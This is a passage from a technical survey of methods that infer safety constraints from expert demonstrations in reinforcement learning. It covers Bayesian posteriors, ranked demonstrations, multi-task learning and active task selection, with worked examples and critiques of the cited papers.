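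If the tunnel and the hill can have penalties too, training keeps raising them, because the ten trips include neither route and the model's prediction for each approaches zero without reaching it. The method therefore still favors strict explanations, but in a softer form. The published gradient has no term that limits these penalties, so the size of the hill's penalty depends partly on when training stops.

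The earlier comparison with the greedy algorithm does not test how well the method handles violations, because its expert never violated a constraint. The 2022 paper also describes the result more cautiously, as a similar fit to the demonstrations and equal or better recovery of the constraints.

Further tests on random grids allowed violations. Each grid had six squares of each colour and six penalised squares, and each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. A random move could therefore put the expert on a penalised square, which would rule out a hard constraint there. Glazier and colleagues used ten sets of up to 100 demonstrations and found that false positives and missed constraints both became less common with more demonstrations.

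These tests provide little evidence about deliberate trade-offs, such as speeding in an emergency. Each violation carried a penalty of 50 and each straight move a penalty of 4, so breaking a rule on purpose was worthwhile only if it saved more than 12 straight moves. The demonstrators were also simulated, and the researchers left experiments with people for later.

Penalties on colours and moves can carry over to a new layout. In the 2022 study, the researchers learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the colours and the penalised squares. They then trained the method on 50 demonstrations from the new grid, starting either from scratch or from the penalties already learned. Over 50 random grids, starting from the learned penalties led to faster training, higher reward and a closer fit. This is not surprising, because that version had learned from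 100 demonstrations in total, compared with 50 for the version trained from scratch.

### A probability for every set of constraints

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) uses the demonstrations to estimate a posterior distribution over combinations of forbidden states and penalty size. The distribution shows how sure the observer should be, which a penalty or a list of prohibitions alone does not.

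Their likelihood uses maximum causal entropy and treats each recorded choice separately. For a set C and a penalty λ, it is

P(D | C, λ) ∝ Π exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where the product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and Q and V come from the soft Bellman recursion with the penalty included. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate, so they cancel. The observer can therefore use fragments of trajectories and even isolated state-action pairs. The exact likelihood of each choice also avoids the error in the ferry example, where the greedy ranking was right only on average.

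In their survey, Liu and colleagues write the penalty as λ times the logarithm of an indicator that is zero for forbidden actions. Taken literally, this makes the penalty infinite for any positive λ. Violations can have positive probability only if the penalty is finite, so here λ is the amount subtracted from the reward.

A grid of 81 squares has about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible sets of forbidden states, too many to check one by one. The method draws samples from the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk through the possible explanations. With a uniform prior, it works like this:

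1. Start with a random set of forbidden states and a random penalty.
2. Propose a small change. Either switch one state between permitted and forbidden, or add a random amount to the penalty.
3. Run the soft Bellman recursion for the new proposal and calculate the likelihood of the recorded choices.
4. Accept the proposal if the likelihood rises. If it falls to a fraction r of its previous value, accept the proposal with probability r and otherwise keep the old explanation.
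5. Record the current explanation and return to step 2.

In the long run, the chain visits each explanation in proportion to its posterior probability, so the share of samples in which a state is forbidden estimates the probability that a constraint covers that state.

The valley is small enough that we can calculate the posterior directly. Suppose the penalty is fixed at 3 and the record again contains nine field trips and one bridge trip. The table gives the probability that each route is forbidden, for two priors.

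| Route | Prior of 50% for each route | Prior of 10% for each route |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | above 99.9% | 99% |
| Tunnel | 93% | 56% |
| Hill | 74% | 22% |
| Field | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

The greedy algorithm infers no constraints from this record, but the posterior identifies the bridge with either prior. The posterior also shows how much the conclusions about the tunnel and the hill depend on the prior. An observer who kept only the most probable set would lose this information. With the 50% prior, that set forbids the bridge, the tunnel and the hill, which is the trivial solution again.

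Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. They also propose using the posterior to decide which demonstrations to request next and to plan routes that are safe under several plausible sets of constraints.

The method is computationally demanding because every proposal requires a new run of the soft Bellman recursion. A hierarchical version reduces the computation by inferring constraints in separate parts of the environment and then combining them. According to Liu and colleagues, extending the method from discrete to continuous states remains an open problem.

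### Demonstrations sorted from good to bad

A single penalty for all forbidden states makes brushing a branch as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, give each feature its own penalty and a binary variable that indicates whether it is a constraint. They learn both from demonstrations that a person has sorted into groups, such as good, bad and very bad.

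The method compares each demonstration in a better group with each one in a worse group. If r̄ᵢ and r̄ⱼ are their average rewards per step, the probability that the person prefers demonstration i is

exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) / [exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βr̄ⱼ)].

Here m is a margin, not the eliminated mass. Without it, a pair provides little information once the model orders it correctly. With β = 1 and m = 0, a gap of 3 in average reward gives the correct order a probability of 95%, so widening the gap would barely improve the fit. With m = 2.9, the same gap gives only 52%, which pushes the model to assign the worse demonstration a much lower average reward.

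The sampler again proposes switching one constraint on or off, or changing one penalty, and then accepts or rejects the change. But it does not have to calculate how an expert would act under each proposed change, because the likelihood depends only on the rewards of the recorded demonstrations.

In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal while avoiding two regions, with penalties of 10 and 100. The researchers supplied 60 good, 60 bad and 60 very bad demonstrations. With every margin set to zero, the method identified both constraints. A version without the on-off switches also penalized features that were not constraints. Adding margins brought the estimated penalties closer to the true ones. The researchers chose the margins knowing that the gap between bad and very bad demonstrations was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. They took this ratio from the true rewards,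 but a real user would have to estimate it.

Two more tests used simulated running robots, with a penalty for passing a certain point on the track. Papadimitriou and Brown compared their method with the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues.

| Robot | Position of boundary | Mean squared error, ranked groups | Mean squared error, soft-constraint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 8 | 0.073 | 69.74 |
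| Ant (four legs) | 10 | 0.20 | 103.37 |

The errors correspond to typical distances of less than half a unit for ranked groups, but more than 8 and 10 units for the soft-constraint method, which tended to place the boundary near the robots' starting point. The ranking method was also six to seven times faster. However, it received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, labeled as such, while the soft-constraint method received 200 supposedly good ones, some of which broke the constraint. Much of the advantage may come from the labels. Sorting demonstrations is also close to the work that Scobee and Sastry hoped to avoid, although the ranking method uses the bad runs as evidence instead of wasting them.

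### Experts with different goals

A data set may also mislead the observer if it mixes people who want different things. Suppose every route in the valley is open, half the travellers are in a hurry, and the other half always take the hill for its view. The chance that ten trips all miss the field is 28%. An observer who thinks everyone is in a hurry would calculate that chance as 7% and may conclude that the field is closed.

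In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), Shah, Lisowska and colleagues look for constraints that apply to everyone while learning a separate reward for each type of expert. The recordings carry no labels, so the method has to work out who is who. If type k makes up a share πₖ of the data and has reward weights wₖ, a trajectory that obeys the constraints has probability

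P(ξ) = Σₖ πₖ exp(wₖ·φ(ξ)) / Z(C, wₖ),

and any other trajectory has probability zero. The method repeats three steps until the likelihood settles.

1. Clustering: calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each type, given the current rewards and constraints.
2. Reward fitting: update the shares, then adjust each type's weights to bring its expected feature counts closer to those of its trajectories. A trajectory that probably belongs to a type counts more towards that type's weights.
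3. Greedy selection: among the states that no expert visited, forbid the one that most increases the likelihood of the whole data set. Continue until the improvement is no longer above the threshold.

The method never removes a constraint. It starts from random reward weights, so it may wrongly forbid a state in the first round because of a poor estimate and keep that constraint after the estimate improves.

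The main demonstration used a deterministic 6-by-6 grid with grass, rock, water and plain tiles. One expert preferred grass and the other preferred rock, and neither could enter water. From 20 shuffled trajectories, ten from each expert, the method identified the water tiles as forbidden and recovered both preferences. It also labeled as forbidden several permitted tiles that neither expert had visited, including a plain one at the top right.

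The learned rewards also gave water negative weights, so the model accounts for the experts' avoidance of water twice, in the rewards and in the constraints. Because the experts never enter water, reward fitting lowers its weight before the method forbids the water tiles. A sufficiently negative weight would make water so unattractive that forbidding it would no longer improve the fit. The result may therefore depend on how far the weights move before greedy selection begins.

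On a smaller 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones. Their method had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the greedy method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the neural-network method of *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If each square is labelled as forbidden or permitted, 0.25 means about six mistakes among the 25 squares and 0.027 means fewer than one. The new method took about 2.4 times as long as the greedy one but was about 13 times faster than the neural network.

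Clustering does not seem to explain most of this improvement. The researchers repeated their experiment on 50 mixed data sets, using either one type of expert or two.

| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 86% | 87% |
| Share of real constraints found | 94% | 96% |

A single learned reward did almost as well as two, although the data came from two types of expert. Using two types raised the log-likelihood per trajectory significantly, but only from −203.73 to −203.70. The advantage over the earlier methods may come mainly from learning the reward, which those methods take as given.

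The paper is inconsistent about when greedy selection stops. Its main formula and pseudocode compare the threshold with the increase in total log-likelihood, while its discussion of the results uses the average increase per trajectory. Only the average matches Scobee and Sastry's divergence-based rule. With 20 trajectories, one type of expert and a threshold of 0.05, a constraint must eliminate at least 4.9% of the probability under the average rule, but only 0.25% under the total rule, which becomes more permissive as the data set grows.

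The researchers found that the false positive rate fell with more demonstrations and took this as proof that they had corrected for the size of the data set. But extra demonstrations also rule out false candidates, which could lower the rate under either rule.

Allowing for different goals does not help with violations. Only unvisited states are candidate constraints, so if one expert steps into the water once, that tile stops being a candidate for every expert. The user must also specify in advance how many types of expert there are.

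### Matching the repair to the imperfection

The choice between these methods depends on what is wrong with the demonstrations and on what else the observer knows.

| Imperfection | Suitable repair | What the observer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Experts sometimes ignore a rule for a whole run | A mixture with a violation rate | The rate, or a prior for it |
| The known reward omits dislikes or other costs | Learned penalties, as in Glazier and colleagues | A cut-off, if the result must be a list of bans |
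| Experts make occasional violations, or recordings are incomplete | A posterior over constraints, as in Papadimitriou and colleagues | A prior over sets of constraints |
| Some violations are much worse than others | Ranked groups, as in Papadimitriou and Brown | Demonstrations sorted by quality |
| Experts have different goals, or the scale of the reward is unknown | Clustering and reward fitting, as in Shah and colleagues | The number of types, and recordings without violations |

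Some of the repairs could work together. For example, adding a violation rate to Shah and colleagues' likelihood would let a tile remain a candidate after one expert had stepped on it. None of the five stops the noisy-expert model from counting near-identical paths as separate options. The ranking method avoids that problem because it doesn't need to predict which path an expert will choose.

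## Telling unvisited states from forbidden ones

The observer can infer the wrong constraints even from an expert who fits the model exactly, with the right β, no hidden preferences and no violations. The expert may miss a permitted state by chance, and the observer may then infer that it is forbidden. Shah and colleagues' method produced such false positives for several harmless tiles that neither expert had visited. The observer also overlooks a forbidden state that no expert would have entered anyway. The record contains no visits to the state in either case. The cases differ in how often an unconstrained expert would have gone there, which is the state's eliminated mass.

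### The probability that a constraint exists

Stocking and colleagues turned eliminated mass into a probability in 2021. Suppose a candidate constraint has prior probability p and eliminated mass m, and N independent demonstrations all avoid it. If the constraint exists, the demonstrations were certain to avoid it. If it doesn't, each one avoids it by coincidence with probability 1 − m, and all N do so with probability (1 − m)ᴺ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the constraint exists is

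p / [p + (1 − m)ᴺ (1 − p)].

This formula corrects two errors in the 2021 paper's version. The

 paper has a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus, and it sets the probability that demonstrations avoid a real constraint to 0, although it should be 1 according to the derivation. With m = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the printed formula gives −0.18 after 10 demonstrations and 1.11 after 50, neither of which is a valid probability. The corrected formula gives 0.13 and 0.91.

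The table shows the result for other eliminated masses, with the same prior of 0.05.

| Eliminated mass | After 10 demonstrations | After 50 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | above 0.999 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 56 |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.080 | 586 |
| 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 5,886 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No number is enough |

The formula assumes that there is at most one constraint and that it could only be the candidate the algorithm ranked highest. It therefore gives that candidate too high a probability when the algorithm has searched a long list. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates and a 5% chance that one of them is real, so each has a prior of 0.0005. If 50 demonstrations visit all but one candidate, and that one has an eliminated mass of 0.1, its posterior probability is about 0.09, but the formula gives 0.91.

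Other constraints also change the eliminated mass. After ten trips across the field with β = 1 and a prior of 0.05, the probability that the tunnel is closed is 0.12 if the bridge is open and 0.47 if the bridge is closed, because more traffic would go through the tunnel if the bridge were closed. Stocking and colleagues considered the calculation for several constraints at once intractable and left it for future work. Papadimitriou and colleagues' 2022 Bayesian sampler approximates it on small grids.

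### Constraints that leave no trace

When the eliminated mass is zero, the posterior equals the prior p, however many demonstrations the observer collects. The posterior therefore distinguishes states that a plain list of constraints would treat alike. A visited state has probability 0 of being forbidden, and an unvisited state on an attractive route has a probability near 1. An unvisited state that nobody had reason to enter stays near p, but a robot relying on the list would treat it as safe.

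When the expert is closer to optimal, each trip that avoids the hill is weaker evidence that the hill is closed. If the other three routes are open and β = 1, it takes 181 such trips to raise the probability that the hill is closed from 5% to 95%. At β = 5, it takes about 19 million. In the limit of a perfect expert, only trajectories better than the expert's provide evidence of a constraint, as in the 2018 argument of Chou and colleagues.

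Trips to a different destination can show whether the hill is closed, even though these trips cannot. Suppose the traveller has to reach a farm that is one hour away over the hill and three hours away by road. With β = 1, an unconstrained traveller would go over the hill 88% of the time, so three trips by road would be enough to raise the probability of a closure from 5% to 97%. A single trip over the hill would prove that it is open.

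### Learning from several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) based a method on this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They argued that earlier work, including the methods of Scobee and Sastry and of McPherson and colleagues, often forbids everything the expert did not do. A noisy expert without constraints has some chance of visiting every reachable state, so a method that looks for differences between that expert and the real one does better by forbidding every state the real expert did not visit.

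This criticism is fair of the likelihood, which always favours the trivial solution, but less fair of Scobee and Sastry's complete algorithm, which has a stopping rule to prevent it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same weakness when it learns from a single task.

Their remedy is to look for one constraint that explains the behaviour of experts with different rewards in the same environment. For K tasks with known rewards r₁, …, r_K, they solve

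max over c, min over π₁, …, π_K, max over λ₁, …, λ_K > 0 of Σₖ [J(πₖᴱ, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc)].

As before, J is the expected total of a reward or cost under a policy, and πₖᴱ is the expert's policy for task k. The cost c is the same for every task, but each task has its own weight λₖ. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, find the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint.
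2. Choose the cost that separates these policies most clearly from the experts, averaged over tasks. Consider only costs under which every expert stays within the limit.

A state that looks suspicious in one task may be on an expert's route in another, which makes it costly to forbid.

Kim and colleagues ask how many tasks would identify the true cost completely. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends on each state-action pair. If the constraint keeps an expert from earning more reward, the expert's total cost will equal the limit, so the true cost must give all such experts the same total. Each pair of experts therefore gives one equation that the cost must satisfy. Their lemma states that, with |S| states and |A| actions, the equations from |S||A| optimal experts with sufficiently different behaviour determine the cost up to scale. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, this would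 mean 648 experts.

The lemma omits one ambiguity. The shares always add up to 1, so the equations still hold if the same constant is added to every cost. The observer can remove this ambiguity by also requiring each expert's total cost to equal the limit.

Kim and colleagues consider complete identification too strong a goal, since a robot needs to know only about the places its tasks might take it. So they prove a second result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, at least one constraint found during training leads to policies that, on average over new tasks, are almost as safe as the experts and earn almost as much reward. With 1,000 candidate constraints and 95% confidence, the bound in their proof requires about 2,100 tasks to keep the loss of reward within 5% of the possible range, and the safety guarantee requires more.

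Far fewer tasks were enough in their experiment. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze from one of two starting points on the left to one of ten goals in the right-hand column. The robot could pass through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The experts knew where the walls were and avoided them, while the learner knew the rewards but not the walls. Kim and colleagues print the results on a 10-by-10 grid with 36 wall squares and 64 open ones. The table below shows the errors counted from that grid.

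| Source of the constraint | Open squares marked as wall | Wall squares missed |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 0 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, results averaged | 16 | 0 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, highest value kept | 33 | 0 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 0 | 0 |

The single-task constraint put false walls on seven of the ten goals. Averaging did not help, because the classifiers trained without a particular route outweighed the one trained with it. When the method learned from all the tasks together, every expert's visits counted as evidence that a state was allowed. The experts' routes to the ten goals covered most of the open maze, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work if whole corridors went unused.

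### States from which failure is inevitable

Whatever the task, a careful expert never enters the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which breaking the constraint is inevitable. So safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the failure set, the states that actually break the constraint, from the rest of the tube. Qadri and colleagues proved that an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' method returns the whole tube.

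The proof compares two noisy experts. Let ρ₀(s) be how often an expert with no constraint visits state s, and ρ_E(s) how often the real expert does. The best classifier for telling the two experts' states apart gives each state the score

c(s) = log[ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s)].

The unconstrained expert has some chance of visiting every state, so ρ₀ is positive everywhere. The real expert never enters the tube, but the randomness in the model gives every state outside the tube a positive ρ_E. The score is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, so a learner that forbids the states with infinite scores forbids exactly the tube.

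Scobee and Sastry's removal of dead ends produces the same set in a deterministic MDP, because the states left with no actions are those from which a violation is unavoidable. The posterior formula cannot distinguish the two sets either. With the bridge closed, the causeway leading to it has an eliminated mass of zero, so further trips never change the probability that the causeway is also closed.

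The larger set does no harm if the robot has the same dynamics as the expert. Qadri and colleagues point out that it can even speed up learning by ruling out, early on, policies that are bound to fail, much as planning is easier with a value function than with a reward alone.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In a finite dataset, safe states that the expert did not visit also have a ρ_E of zero, so the classifier cannot distinguish them from states in the tube. Demonstrations from several tasks reduce the problem, because only one of the experts needs to visit a given safe state. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in their car experiment to a lack of coverage. They had limited the number of tasks because the method had to train a new policy for each one.

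### When there are too few demonstrations

In continuous tasks, an observer often has no list of candidate constraints, and so can't use the probability mass they eliminate to judge how much data is enough. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead let the user choose a confidence level. Their method aims to learn a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

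A neural network compares each trajectory with every demonstration and produces a probability distribution over φ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how permissible the trajectory is. One interpretation of φ is the share of people who would call the trajectory safe. Earlier methods used the average of such a distribution, but Subramanian and colleagues use a cautious lower value. At 90% confidence, this value is the number that φ exceeds with probability 0.9.

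This makes the constraint sensitive to the amount of data. The network outputs a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of evidence for and against the trajectory. With five counts in favour and none against, the cautious value at 90% confidence is 0.68. With 50 in favour and none against, it is 0.96. The constraint is therefore strict when a user has few demonstrations and loosens as more arrive.

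To test whether the data are sufficient, the user also states how much reward the robot must earn. If a policy trained under the cautious constraint earns less, the user concludes that there are too few demonstrations, collects more, and repeats the process.

Subramanian and colleagues tried this on a simulated two-legged walking robot that was forbidden to move too far backwards. At 80% confidence, the share of runs with a violation fell below 20% whether they used 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. Results for three other robots were similar, but in a pendulum task the violation rate stayed high even with 300 demonstrations.

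A violation rate below 20% is a weak check on the claim of 80% confidence, since a constraint that forbids nearly everything would easily pass. The pendulum also shows that the requested confidence is not guaranteed. A low reward does not always mean that more data would help. If the true constraint makes the user's target impossible, the test will indicate that more demonstrations are needed, however many are collected. Comparing every new trajectory with every demonstration is also slow, and the experiments with simulated robots took an average of 80 hours.

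### Asking for informative demonstrations

An observer who can choose the tasks can test a doubtful region by looking for a start and a goal for which the expert would naturally pass through it if it were permitted. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) does this for robots that minimise path length. It represents the constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that also gives the uncertainty of the estimate at each point.

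1. Use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to find where the demonstrations press against an unknown constraint, and fit the Gaussian process to those points.
2. Draw several possible constraints from it. On the boundary of each, find the point where the uncertainty is greatest.
3. Choose a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that a short path between them is likely to run along the boundary there.
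4. Ask the expert to demonstrate the new task, add the result to the data and repeat.

The observer doesn't know whether the boundary curves outwards or inwards near the chosen point, so the algorithm requests one demonstration suited to each case.

The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured the share of test points each approach correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

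| Simulated robot and forbidden region | Chosen tasks | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first curved shape | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second curved shape | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third curved shape | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter with 12 state variables, hourglass | 99.19% | 94.23% |

The differences are larger than they look because most test points are easy. With the first shape, random tasks led to 53 errors in 2,500 points, and chosen tasks led to one. Most of the improvement was near the boundaries, where a robot most needs accuracy. The gain was much smaller for a rectangular obstacle and a simpler robot, where accuracy was 97.62% with chosen tasks and 96.92% with random ones. The method also did better on a real robot arm with seven joints, but the researchers gave no accuracy figure because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample thoroughly.

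The algorithm may request a task that begins inside the forbidden region, because it accepts a start or a goal whose estimated probability of being safe is as low as 55%, or 30% for the start in one of its two searches. This is harmless with a simulated expert, but a person would have to recognise the danger and refuse. Although the refusal would be strong evidence of a constraint, the algorithm has no step that uses it.
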